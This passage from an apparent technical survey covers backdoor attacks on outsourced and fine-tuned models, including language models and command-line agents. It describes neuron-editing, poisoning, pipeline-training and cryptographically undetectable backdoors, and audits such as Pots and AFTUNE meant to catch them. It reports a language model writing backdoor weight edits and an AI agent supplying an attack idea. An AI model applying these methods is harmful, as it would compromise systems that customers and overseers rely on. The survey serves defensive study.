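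1. Switch off each neuron in turn and measure accuracy on about 100 examples, to find neurons that the network can do without.
2. Among these, choose the ones that respond most differently to clean and triggered inputs, and strengthen their incoming weights until the two sets of responses barely overlap.
3. Strengthen the connections from these neurons to the attacker's chosen class, so that this class wins whenever they are active.

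In image networks, the attacker can also replace a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern, so that they respond strongly wherever the pattern appears. The attacker can then adjust the neurons' biases, the constants added to their inputs, to keep the neurons near zero on clean inputs. With this adjustment, later training on clean data produces almost no gradient to change the edited weights.

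The edited networks did what the attacker wanted on at least 96% of triggered inputs and lost at most about three percentage points of accuracy. Hong and colleagues needed 50 to 250 examples to make the edits, whereas their poisoning attacks used 5–20% of the training set. Most edits took a few minutes, but editing a large face-recognition network took about an hour.

In deeper networks, the method required Hong and colleagues to optimise the trigger's appearance along with the weights. This takes away some of the attacker's freedom to choose a trigger, which was a main advantage of backdoors over adversarial examples.

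An outsourced trainer already has the customer's data and plenty of computing power, so needing fewer examples is only a small benefit. The larger benefit is probably that many defences assume a poisoned training run. Filtering the training data, for instance, can't stop a backdoor that didn't come from the data.

Hand-editing a backdoor into a network's weights took expertise in 2022, but a general-purpose language model can now do it. In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) gave five language models the weights of a trained network and a written description of the backdoor to insert. The models could not see task data, run the network or compute gradients. Only OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three target networks: a small digit classifier, the 18-layer image classifier ResNet-18, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model fine-tuned to sort news articles.

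| Network and task | Clean accuracy before the attack | Method | Clean accuracy after | Attack success rate | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, digits | 94.99% | Poisoned training | 95.19% | 99.82% | 214,748 |
| | | Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 94.99% | 100% | 6 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.96% | Poisoned training | 90.67% | 94.58% | About 11.2 million |
| | | Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 90.53% | 100% | 83,407 |
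| Qwen2.5-0.5B, news articles | 94.79% | Poisoned training | 94.02% | 100% | About 493 million |
| | | Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 94.50% | 100% | 119,300 |

The other four language models successfully backdoored the digit network, but none got above 3.45% attack success on Qwen. Smaller edits were sometimes more noticeable. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash changed fewer weights in ResNet-18 than GPT-6 Astra did, yet accuracy fell to 69.47%, low enough to fail any sensible accuracy check, and the network labelled almost a quarter of ordinary images from other classes as aeroplanes. Wang and colleagues lack complete records of their editing attempts, so the table shows how well the finished edits work but not how often a request produces one.

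A backdoor in a language model that operates software can be just as small. In *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), Zeng, Severi and colleagues describe Lazarus, a method that rewrites dormant neurons, whose removal barely changes the model's predictions. Each neuron $n$ in the model's last feed-forward layer adds the following vector to the model's internal state:

$$a_n(h)\,w^d_n, \qquad a_n(h) = \mathrm{silu}(\langle w^g_n, h\rangle)\,\langle w^u_n, h\rangle$$

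Here $h$ is the internal state that reaches the layer, and $w^g_n$, $w^u_n$ and $w^d_n$ are the neuron's weights. The function silu is close to zero for large negative inputs and leaves large positive ones almost unchanged. The attacker picks $w^g_n$ so that $\langle w^g_n, h\rangle$ is strongly negative on ordinary text and positive when the trigger is present, so the neuron's output stays near zero without the trigger. The output weights $w^d_n$ push the model towards one particular token, which is a word or piece of a word. Several such neurons, active one after another, make the model write a command token by token.

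A backdoor in Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model that works on a command line, needed only seven of more than 12,000 neurons. Fitted on 23 example runs, it produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of tests with the trigger and in none without it. The larger Qwen3.6-27B was harder to backdoor, and the success rate was 51.0% with 23 examples and 83.7% with 2,393. A command of a few tokens can do serious harm because it can download and run a longer program. The core idea for the attack came from Claude Code, an AI agent, in February 2026.

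### Removing the evidence

The provider can remove evidence of the attack after training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a malicious employee who adds backdoor examples to the training set and deletes them once training is over. A customer who then asks to see the training set would receive a clean one.

The deletion would be only one of many possible ways to falsify the training record. The threat model in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) includes a trainer who uses forbidden examples, changes the agreed settings, skips or repeats training steps, alters the optimiser's internal state, or tampers with the record of where the data came from. Training audits try to make the training record hard to fake. Some mathematical results suggest that the weights alone may not reveal a backdoor.

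### Paid fine-tuning of language models

Outsourced training now often means fine-tuning an existing language model. Jin and colleagues report that customers have fine-tuned hundreds of thousands of models through OpenAI's service alone. Security research on these services often assumes an honest provider and a malicious customer. In *Surgery* (2026), for example, the customer uploads harmful examples and the provider has to keep the resulting model safe.

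*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studies the reverse case, in which a customer sends a pretrained language model and a dataset to a provider, who has full control of the fine-tuning and returns the weights. This is the *BadNets* scenario, except that the model is already pretrained. One of the attacks tested, CBA, places several trigger words in different parts of the prompt and activates only when all of them are present, so a customer is unlikely to set it off by accident.

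When the task was to sort tweets into six emotions, CBA worked on every triggered input for two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama-2 and DeepSeek-R1, and on 74.9% for the older GPT2-XL. The backdoored Llama-2 classified 91.3% of clean tweets correctly. Versions without a backdoor scored 91.6% or 92.4%, depending on the fine-tuning method, so the backdoor would be hard to detect by checking accuracy.

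BadEdit, an attack that changes a small number of weights using about 15 examples, also reached 100% attack success on Llama-2, but the model's clean accuracy was only 73.5%. A customer who expected about 92% would reject it. The edit probably adds the backdoor without teaching the model the task, since ordinary fine-tuning afterwards raised accuracy to 94.4%. A provider could avoid the problem by fine-tuning the model honestly before editing it. GPT-6 Astra's edit to the fine-tuned Qwen model followed that order and lowered accuracy by only 0.29 points.

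Backdoors that change free-form text were less reliable in the same experiments. An attack that spreads its trigger over several turns of a conversation succeeded 38% of the time on Llama-2 and 75% on DeepSeek-R1. An attack that inserts a particular line into generated code succeeded 29% of the time on Llama-2 and 10% on DeepSeek-R1. Picking one wrong label out of six is easier to learn than producing a specific harmful passage in the middle of other text. A 10% success rate could still be enough for an attacker whose trigger comes up often.

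### When the provider keeps the weights

Customers who fine-tune a proprietary model usually do not receive the weights. The provider runs the finished model and the customer sends it queries. This weakens the acceptance test, because the provider could answer the test queries with one model and later queries with another.

Jin and colleagues list several ways to cheat such a customer, some of them purely commercial. A provider might charge for three passes over 100,000 examples but make only one over 50,000, or fine-tune a cheaper model than the one in the contract. The provider can also alter individual answers before the customer sees them.

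A provider who can rewrite the model's answers has little need for a backdoor. A backdoor is more useful to someone who can interfere with training but not with the running service, such as the malicious employee in Jin and colleagues' example.

### When several parties do the training

The provider may also be a group of strangers. In pipeline-parallel training, each participant holds a few consecutive layers of the model and passes the results to the next participant. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) showed that one participant in the middle of the pipeline can backdoor the whole model without seeing its input or output text.

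They split a Llama model with 1 billion parameters into four stages and gave the attacker the second. Before the joint training starts, the attacker takes a private copy of the same base model and trains only that stage, until the copy answers harmful requests whenever a trigger word ends the prompt. The difference between the stage's new and old weights, $\Delta$, then represents the backdoor. During the joint training, which used financial conversations, the attacker added a tenth of this difference every 25 steps, ten times in all:

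$$\theta[S_a] \leftarrow \theta[S_a] + 0.1\,\Delta$$

where $\theta[S_a]$ stands for the weights of the attacker's stage. The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. A model trained without the attack answered about 20%, so fine-tuning alone had already made the model somewhat less safe. The loss on ordinary validation data barely changed.

When Ersoy and colleagues added the whole difference at the start, later safety training erased the backdoor, but when they added it gradually, the backdoor still worked on more than 60% of harmful requests. The attacker needs to know the base model and which layers the stage contains. A participant would normally know the base model, and could prepare a separate $\Delta$ for each possible set of layers.

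### What the provider cannot control

A provider can usually reach $a^*$ and can choose a trigger that the validation set is unlikely to contain. After delivery, the customer mostly controls what happens to the model and might train the weights further. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), fine-tuning on an unrelated task substantially reduced a backdoor's success rate, to about 40%, but did not eliminate it.

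The trigger also has to reach the model. Someone has to stick the note on the stop sign, and an attacker may have no way of typing a secret phrase into a company's internal software. The attacker can instead use a trigger that occurs naturally. The *MetaBackdoor* attack responds to the length of the input, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a backdoor that responds to the topic of a request. Zeng and colleagues suggest using the name of a customer's code repository, or of a machine that the model connects to while working. The drawback of natural triggers is that the customer's own tests may contain them too.

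Models that operate software are also harder to attack because the customer chooses the program that turns the model's text into actions. Programs differ in the command format they require, and a command in the wrong format does nothing. When Zeng and colleagues tested one of their edits with a format it had not been fitted to, the model produced exactly the intended action only 40% of the time.

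*Kerkoporta* (2026) reports a similar problem with backdoors in coding agents. When up to 10% of the training data was poisoned, the backdoor sometimes worked in settings like those in the training data but never in unfamiliar ones. Higher poisoning rates, which a provider is free to use, made the backdoor considerably more effective. But it carried over to unfamiliar settings only if the poisoned examples also taught the model to mention the trigger and the harmful action in its written reasoning, which a customer could read.

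## Can a customer detect a provider's backdoor from the weights or the training record?

A customer cannot rely on finding a backdoor by inspecting the weights. For certain kinds of network, researchers have proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that a provider can plant a backdoor that no practical test of the finished model would reveal. The evidence for such undetectable backdoors is weaker for the deep networks and language models that customers usually buy. Checking a record of the training can expose many attacks that inspecting the weights would miss, but the check must also cover the random numbers the provider used.

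Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) formulated the problem mathematically in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company returns an accurate classifier that also approves any application in which someone has changed a few bits, such as the last digits of the requested amount. The company then tells applicants, for a fee, which changes to make. The bank may test the classifier however it likes before using it.

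### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser and colleagues compare an honest training procedure, which returns a classifier $h$, with a malicious one, which returns a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. Whoever holds the key can turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that $\tilde h$ classifies differently. A detector $D$ is a program that examines a classifier and outputs 1 if it judges the classifier to be backdoored. Its advantage is

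$$\left|\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]-\Pr[D(h)=1]\right|$$

A detector's advantage is 0 if it guesses and 1 if it is perfect. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient detector has a negligible advantage. A detector is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size $n$, and its advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$.

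The definition has two versions. Under black-box undetectability, the detector can only submit inputs and read the outputs, like a customer whose provider keeps the weights. Under white-box undetectability, the detector receives the complete model, including the weights.

An accuracy test is an efficient detector, so if a backdoor is undetectable even by queries, the backdoored model must be about as accurate as an honest one and will reach the threshold $a^*$ about as often. However, the definition only covers what happens as $n$ grows, not how large a particular network must be before detection becomes impractical.

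### A signature check that only the key holder can pass

The black-box construction uses digital signatures, which computers also use to confirm who issued a software update. The signer keeps a signing key secret and publishes a verification key. The signer can sign any message with the signing key, and anyone can check the signature with the verification key. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

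Goldwasser and colleagues treat one part of the classifier's input as a message and another part as a possible signature. They add the verification procedure alongside the classifier's ordinary computation, and it overrides the classifier's answer if the signature is valid. In the bank's case, most of the application could serve as the message, and the low-order digits could carry the signature.

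To find the backdoor by querying the model, the bank would have to forge a valid signature. No efficient series of queries can therefore find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers disagree. The method works for any classifier and needs only the assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most cryptography already depends. The trigger also can't be copied the way a sticky note on a stop sign can, because someone who sees several signed loan applications still cannot sign a new one.

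The construction is easier to detect for a customer who has the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the verification procedure, so the customer may notice a part of the network that does not belong there. However, they show that for some signature schemes the procedure fits into a network only four layers deep. A customer who found it still could not work out an input that activates the backdoor, because the weights contain only the verification key.

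### Tampering only with the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who can read every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to random Fourier features, a method of training a network with one hidden layer. Its prediction is

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)\right)$$

Each $g_i$ is a vector of random numbers from the standard normal distribution, and each $b_i$ is a random shift. The method draws these once, and training sets only the weights $w_i$, which determine how much each of the $m$ cosine features counts. The predicted class is the sign (sgn) of the weighted sum.

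The malicious provider trains the $w_i$ exactly as agreed, on exactly the agreed data. The only change is in how the provider draws the $g_i$. Each one looks like an ordinary random vector, but its product with a secret key $k$ is always close to a whole number plus one half. Adding $k$ to an input therefore turns the angle inside every cosine by about half a circle:

$$\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+k\rangle+b_i)\big)\approx-\cos\big(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\big)$$

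Every feature changes sign, so the total does too, and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

The vectors lie in thin parallel layers along the direction of the key, a pattern cryptographers call Gaussian pancakes. From any other direction, they look like a normal cloud of points. An efficient detector would have to solve the continuous learning with errors problem. Solving it efficiently would also give efficient quantum algorithms for finding short vectors in lattices (high-dimensional grids), and much of modern cryptography assumes that no such algorithms exist. The proof holds even if the customer sees the training data and all the random numbers used in training.

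Anyone who obtains an input both with and without the trigger can copy this backdoor, because subtracting one from the other gives the key. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report a more serious weakness, which they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. Without the key, an outsider can efficiently find adversarial examples that are stronger than the ones the key provides. The outsider's method should also work on honestly trained networks of this kind, since otherwise it could be used to detect the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues' proof still shows that a provider can tamper undetectably, but an attacker would gain little from this construction because the key gives no real advantage over outsiders.

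In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built the backdoor using only numpy and scipy, two standard Python libraries. Their work mainly shows that an attacker needs no specialist cryptographic software. They also ran statistical tests on the weights and outputs and found no evidence of a difference between backdoored and clean models. Most of these tests used a sampler that only approximates the distribution in the proof, though they also derived an exact sampler. They did not try to reproduce the argument that detection is hard, and passing a handful of tests does not show that every efficient detector would fail.

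### Deep networks with a frozen first layer

Bogdanov and colleagues extend white-box undetectability to networks with many layers and make it statistical. Even a detector with unlimited computing time would then have only a small advantage. They require three things of the network:

- The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix $A$ of independent, normally distributed random numbers. It turns $n$ input values into a smaller number, $m$, and training never changes it.
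- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, such as pixel values.

The provider first picks a secret key $z$, a random list of $n$ entries that are each $+1$ or $-1$. It then draws every row of $A$ at random, subject to the condition that the row's product with $z$ is almost zero. For any input $x$,

$$A(x+z)=Ax+Az\approx Ax$$

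The later layers cannot amplify the small remaining difference much, so $x$ and $x+z$ produce almost the same output. The provider does the rest of the training honestly.

The main theorem gives one bound on how detectable the backdoor is and another on how much power it gives the key holder:

$$\epsilon=\tilde O\left(\sqrt{\frac{m}{n}}\right),\qquad \text{strength}\;\geq\;\tilde\Omega\left(\frac{2^{n/m}}{\sqrt{nm}\;\beta_{\text{upper}}}\right)$$

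Here $\epsilon$ is the total variation distance between the honest and backdoored models, which equals the largest advantage any detector could have. The symbols $\tilde O$ and $\tilde\Omega$ mean "at most" and "at least", ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The distortion $\beta_{\text{upper}}$ measures how unevenly the later layers can stretch distances.

Strength compares the key holder with an outsider. It is the smallest distance between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve with any pair of different inputs, divided by the largest distance between the outputs for $x$ and $x+z$. If strength is above 1, the key holder can find two different inputs whose outputs are closer together than any efficient outsider can achieve. The bound on strength assumes that certain lattice problems are hard, but the bound on $\epsilon$ does not.

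Suppose that $n$ is 10,000 and $m$ is 100. Ignoring the hidden factors, no detector has an advantage above about 0.1, and the strength is about $10^{27}$ divided by $\beta_{\text{upper}}$. The distortion grows with depth. A common activation function multiplies negative numbers by 0.01, so each layer that uses it can multiply $\beta_{\text{upper}}$ by 100. Ten such layers could raise $\beta_{\text{upper}}$ to $10^{20}$, which would still leave a strength of about $10^7$.

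Summing the squares of the matrix's entries is a simple test that comes close to the limit on detection. The backdoor makes each row's product with $z$ almost zero, which removes a little of the matrix's variation and lowers the sum by about $m$ on average. In an honest matrix, the sum averages $mn$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2mn}$. With the sizes above, the backdoor shifts it by only 0.07 standard deviations, far too little for a customer to notice in a single model.

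Unlike a sticker that flips a label with a small change to the input, Bogdanov and colleagues' key changes every input value but leaves the output almost the same. They suggest that an attacker could use such pairs of very different inputs with nearly the same output to create false matches or missed detections in sensitive systems. The theorem does not let the attacker make a classifier label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

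Ordinary classifiers do not meet the requirements because their last layers reduce many internal values to a few class scores, so some very different internal states produce the same scores. Bogdanov and colleagues therefore demonstrated the backdoor on a network that outputs an embedding, a list of numbers that represents an image's content. They used Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. A linear classifier working from the embeddings reached about 89% accuracy, so the network was still useful despite its frozen random layer. In their example, a backdoored picture of an ankle boot was much closer to the original than another ankle boot picture was.

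The demonstration does not show that the theorem protects a network of that size. The network's first layer reduces 784 pixel values to 256, which makes $\sqrt{m/n}$ about 0.57, so the bound does not rule out a fairly good detector. The formula for strength, again without its hidden factors, gives a value below 1. In separate tests on a single layer, with $n$ at 100 and $m$ between 10 and 30, three algorithms searched for an alternative to the key, and the best results were over 100 million times worse than the key. But those tests used a more extreme key than the theorem allows. Bogdanov and colleagues think that efficient detectors would probably still fail to find it, but have not proved this.

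### Backdoors in ordinary image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 describe attempts to extend undetectable backdoors to the image classifiers that people use in practice. Both build on a problem called sparse PCA, which Goldwasser and colleagues had used to backdoor another type of network with one hidden layer. In this problem, a detector receives many random vectors and must decide whether they are pure noise or vary slightly more along one hidden direction, most of whose entries are zero. If the extra variation is small enough, researchers believe that no efficient method can distinguish the two cases.

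In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) backdoor a trained classifier by changing some of the weights in its fully connected layers. They add a small signal along a hidden sparse direction, then cover it with random noise. The signal carries the trigger's effect from layer to layer to the attacker's chosen class. They prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from a noisy copy of the clean classifier is at least as hard as sparse PCA. The noisy copy gives the same answers as the clean classifier if the clean classifier's highest-scoring class leads by a large enough margin.

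*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) objects to that comparison because ordinary training does not produce weights with this added noise. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copy contains no backdoor and behaves like the original, so a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. That definition is reasonable, but a cautious customer might accept this mistake and reject any model whose weights look artificially noisy.

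In tests on CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded on 93.5% to 99.6% of triggered images, depending on the architecture. Three published detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, which is close to guessing. But accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to 8.5 points, and a customer who knew the original classifier's accuracy would easily notice an eight-point loss without looking at the weights. The proof describes what happens as layers grow, so it can be correct and still offer little protection against detection at the sizes tested.

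Eggen and colleagues use a direction the classifier has already learned. They record the network's internal activity for two classes, find the direction that best separates them, and keep only its largest entries. They modify the weights of a layer just before the output so that the weights vary more along this direction, and merge that layer into the output layer. The finished network has the usual architecture and differs from the clean one only in its output weights. They use optimisation to find a trigger that pushes images of one class towards the other.

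They show that detecting this backdoor amounts to telling apart two unknown distributions of weights. They conjecture that this is intractable in practice, but do not prove that the backdoor is undetectable. They tested five defences, including pruning, adding noise to the weights, and Neural Cleanse, which searches for unusually small triggers. None removed the backdoor without making the model unusable.

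| Work | Networks covered | Proved | Only measured or conjectured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | Any classifier | No efficient querying finds the backdoor | Whether an attacker could also hide it in the weights |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One hidden layer with fixed random weights | No efficient detector finds it, even with all the weights | – |
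| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep networks with a frozen random first layer and limited distortion; not ordinary classifiers | No detector of any kind has more than a small advantage; the key holder has a large one | Behaviour at realistic sizes |
| Choudhary and colleagues | Convolutional networks and vision transformers | Efficient detectors cannot separate it from a noisy copy of the clean model | Attack success, accuracy loss and evasion of three detectors |
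| Eggen and colleagues | ResNet-18 and a vision transformer | – | Undetectability conjectured; attack success and resistance to five defences measured |
| Collins and colleagues | One hidden layer with Fourier features | – | Statistical tests found no difference |

The proofs that backdoors can be undetectable are further from practice for language models. Bogdanov and colleagues describe work by Kalavasis and colleagues that covers some language models, using a technique that makes a program unreadable while keeping its behaviour. The technique is far too slow for real use, and the honest models that the backdoored ones are compared with must contain unreadable programs too. A typical backdoor may still leave traces, and scanners for downloaded language models look for the signs that known attacks leave.

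A customer can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. This works if the trigger's change to the input is much smaller than the noise. But more noise makes the model less accurate, and a provider who knows the noise level can design a larger trigger.

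### Repeating part of each training step

If the weights do not reveal a backdoor, the record of how the provider produced them might. In *Pots*, Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025) propose Proof-of-Training-Steps, in which an auditor repeats part of each step while training is under way. After a step, the trainer reports the new weights and a recipe listing the batch of examples, the optimiser, the loss function, the random seeds and any relevant hardware and software details. The auditor starts with the weights from before the step and follows the recipe to update only the last layer, which in a language model turns the internal state into a score for each possible next token. The auditor rejects the step if this layer differs from the trainer's version by more than a threshold based on the differences between honest runs.

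The auditor saves time by not calculating updates for the early layers. For one model, the check took about a third as long as the training step. In an older approach, proof of learning, the auditor retrains whole segments of the run after training has finished. This takes more computation and can miss the small weight changes that a backdoor requires.

Seddik and colleagues tested four language models with roughly 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The trainer reported a clean batch but secretly used one with poisoned examples. In three models, poisoning 10% of the batch made the last layer differ noticeably from the auditor's version. In Llama-3.2-1B, a noticeable difference required 50% poisoning. This exception matters because Llama was also the easiest model to attack. With 10% poisoning, it refused 56.4% of triggered requests, as the attacker intended, although this figure varied widely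 between runs. By rechecking a few more layers, the auditor could detect lower rates of poisoning in Llama.

The method also detected trainers who hid extra poisoned steps. With three hidden steps, the weights diverged more than three times as far as after one poisoned step. But Seddik and colleagues mostly report how far the weights diverged, so it is hard to judge how often a fixed threshold would raise a false alarm.

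The auditor needs the same hardware as the trainer and the complete weights at every step, which a provider of a proprietary model would not hand over. The method also does not suit LoRA, a popular form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the last layer unchanged. Checking several steps at once works less well because errors build up while the early layers stay frozen.

A larger gap is that the auditor checks only whether the weights follow from the reported recipe. A trainer who truthfully reports a poisoned batch will pass, so the customer must also compare every batch with the data they supplied. This comparison would not stop the data-ordering attack by Shumailov and colleagues, which uses only the customer's genuine examples but puts them in a harmful order. The trainer could report that order truthfully, and the auditor would reproduce the harmful update.

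### Spot checks in trusted hardware

AFTUNE, an auditing system developed by Jin and colleagues, lets a customer check fine-tuning without seeing the weights. It relies on a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that can run a program out of reach of the machine's owner and certify which program it ran.

AFTUNE divides the training into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers over a few consecutive steps. At the edges of each block, the provider saves the values that pass between layers, along with the weights and the optimiser's internal state. It sends the customer a hash of each, a short fingerprint that changes if the saved data changes. The customer then chooses some blocks to check, ideally after training has finished, so that the provider cannot know during training which ones will be checked. The trusted hardware recomputes those blocks and compares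 the results with the saved values, allowing for small rounding errors.

Each block takes its starting values from neighbouring blocks, so the checks form a chain. The ends of the chain are the customer's own data and the original model, whose hash the provider must publish before agreeing to any fine-tuning contract.

AFTUNE's overhead depends on the block size. With blocks of four layers and eight steps, it lengthened the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B by 21%, stored 146 GB for every 2,048 examples, and took 48 seconds to recheck one block. Smaller blocks raised the extra training time to 36%.

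The chance of detection depends on how many blocks the provider tampers with. If the customer checks a share $\pi$ of the blocks and the provider has altered $k$ of them, then

$$P_{\text{detect}}\approx1-(1-\pi)^k$$

The table gives results for the same model and block size, with the customer choosing blocks at random.

| What the provider does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
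| Skips half of the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
| Poisons 10% of the examples | 20% | 35.9% |
| Alters 20% of the parameters | 30% | 51.4% |
| Alters 10% of the parameters | 50% | 50.0% |

Laziness is easy to catch because it affects many blocks. Poisoning affects fewer, but poisoned examples must enter through the blocks that take in data, so the customer knows which blocks to check. When the customer concentrated on those blocks, a sampling rate of 10% detected the poisoning 97.8% of the time. The 10% appears to be a share of all blocks, which would include most of the ones that take in data.

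Direct edits to the weights are the hardest to catch. If an edit like those of Hong and colleagues or GPT-6 Astra fits within one block, the chance of detection equals the share of blocks checked. If the customer checks the right block, the edit should be obvious. Both editing attacks that Jin and colleagues tested changed the results by far more than rounding errors would. To be certain of catching an edit, the customer has to check every block. At the settings above, 2,048 examples make roughly 130 blocks, so one trusted processor would need nearly two hours to recheck 76 seconds of training. Several processors could share the work.

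AFTUNE can also check individual answers from the finished model, which helps against a provider who passes the acceptance test with one model and then serves another. These checks made two language models 4% to 15% slower to respond. The model has to use 32-bit arithmetic for them, because the rounding errors of a common 16-bit format are large enough to hide tampering.

Other methods avoid spot checks but are much slower. The provider could run the entire training inside trusted hardware, but for a small image model this took 211 seconds instead of 7, and larger language models did not fit in the trusted memory. With a zero-knowledge proof, the provider could prove mathematically that it did the computation correctly, without revealing the weights or using trusted hardware. According to Jin and colleagues, one such system can add 15 minutes to generating a single token with a 13-billion-parameter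 model. They cite a system that applies these proofs to training, but only to LoRA fine-tuning.

### When the provider chooses the randomness

Repeating the training does not reveal a backdoor that the provider hid in the random numbers. In the Fourier-feature construction, the provider runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, so an auditor who repeats every step will find no error. The same is true of the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, where the provider tampers only with the random draw of the first layer. Publishing the random numbers does not expose the backdoor either, because they look as if they were drawn honestly.

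Goldwasser and colleagues describe three ways to prevent a provider from tampering with the random numbers used in training. The customer can supply the numbers, the provider can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together through a coin-flipping protocol. The protocol is safe as long as at least one server is honest.

For a customer who outsources training, supplying the random numbers is probably the easiest option. The customer only has to send a seed, a short number from which a public program generates the rest. A seed chosen by the provider is less safe but still useful if the auditor regenerates the random numbers from it. To plant a key in a large random matrix, the provider would have to find a seed that produces the right structure, and the search would be hopeless. The provider could still try many seeds and keep one that puts the training examples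 in a favourable order.

Fine-tuning gives the provider less opportunity for this kind of tampering because it starts from an existing model. Publishing that model's hash in advance stops the provider from preparing a special version for one customer, but the provider could still have put a backdoor in the version every customer receives. The danger is less clear for ordinary training, which starts from random weights. The constructions that tamper only with randomness rely on random weights that training never changes, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether an undetectable backdoor could survive if training changed them.

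All these audits also need an agreed training procedure to check against, but many customers pay for expertise as well as computing power, and let the provider choose the architecture, the settings and sometimes the data. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this case much harder and leave it to future work. An audit could confirm that the provider followed its own plan, but the customer would still have to judge whether the provider had designed the plan honestly.

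## Does a backdoor survive when the user retrains only the last layers?

A backdoor can survive if the user leaves the layers that detect the trigger unchanged. The simplest attack only makes the adapted network less accurate on triggered inputs. An attacker who correctly guesses one of the user's new classes in advance can also make the network assign triggered inputs to that class.

Retraining only the last layers is the form of transfer learning that needs the least computation. If the downloaded network has $N$ layers, the user typically copies the first $N-1$, adds a new output layer for the new classes, and freezes the first $K$ layers so that training cannot change their weights. The frozen layers act as a feature extractor, turning an image into a list of numbers that describe its shapes and textures. The remaining layers learn to recognise the user's classes from that list.

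A model's publisher often recommends which layers to freeze. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) cites tutorials in which Google and Facebook suggest training only the last layer. Freezing is still common with newer models. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (2026) notes that systems built on CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, typically keep it frozen.

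### From US signs to Swedish signs

Gu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor in their US traffic-sign network would survive retraining for Swedish signs. They kept the convolutional layers, expanded the output layer from three classes to five, and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images. For comparison, they adapted a US network trained without the backdoor in the same way. The table gives the accuracy of both adapted networks in percent.

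| Swedish sign class | Clean signs, honest network | Clean signs, BadNet | Triggered signs, honest network | Triggered signs, BadNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 68.1 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 40.9 |
| Mandatory | 55.3 | 69.0 | 50.5 | 46.7 |
| Information | 69.5 | 74.0 | 71.9 | 62.4 |
| Prohibitory | 89.7 | 85.8 | 85.4 | 77.5 |
| Other | 59.3 | 61.4 | 56.9 | 44.2 |
| Average | 72.7 | 74.9 | 70.2 | 61.6 |

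A user who compared the two networks on clean signs would have preferred the BadNet. The trigger lowered the BadNet's average accuracy by 13.3 points and the honest network's by 2.5, so the backdoor probably accounts for about 11 points of the BadNet's drop. The effect varies by class. On warning signs, the trigger lowered accuracy by 17.3 points in the honest network and 22.6 in the BadNet, so most of the BadNet's drop on those signs would have happened without a backdoor.

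This attack is weaker than the one on US signs. The Swedish BadNet still classified more than 60% of triggered signs correctly, and the attacker could not choose the wrong labels it gave the rest.

Gu and colleagues confirmed that the neurons that detected the trigger in the US network also responded to it in the Swedish one. The way networks learn suggests why the trigger causes errors without a consistent wrong answer. Training changes a connection's weight in proportion to the activity of the neuron that feeds it. If a neuron is inactive on every clean Swedish image, its connections to the new layers keep roughly the random weights they started with. When the trigger activates the neuron, those weights shift the class scores in an arbitrary direction.

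### Amplifying the trigger neurons

The attacker can strengthen this signal before publishing the model. Gu and colleagues multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by a factor $k$ and then repeated the adaptation to Swedish signs. In the table, accuracies are in percent and differences in percentage points.

| Factor $k$ | Clean accuracy | Triggered accuracy | Drop when the trigger is added | Clean accuracy relative to honest network | Triggered accuracy relative to honest network |
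|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.9 | 61.6 | 13.3 | +2.2 | −8.6 |
| 10 | 71.3 | 49.7 | 21.6 | −1.4 | −20.5 |
| 20 | 68.3 | 45.1 | 23.2 | −4.4 | −25.1 |
| 30 | 65.3 | 40.5 | 24.8 | −7.4 | −29.7 |
| 50 | 62.4 | 34.3 | 28.1 | −10.3 | −35.9 |
| 70 | 60.8 | 32.8 | 28.0 | −11.9 | −37.4 |
| 100 | 59.4 | 30.8 | 28.6 | −13.3 | −39.4 |

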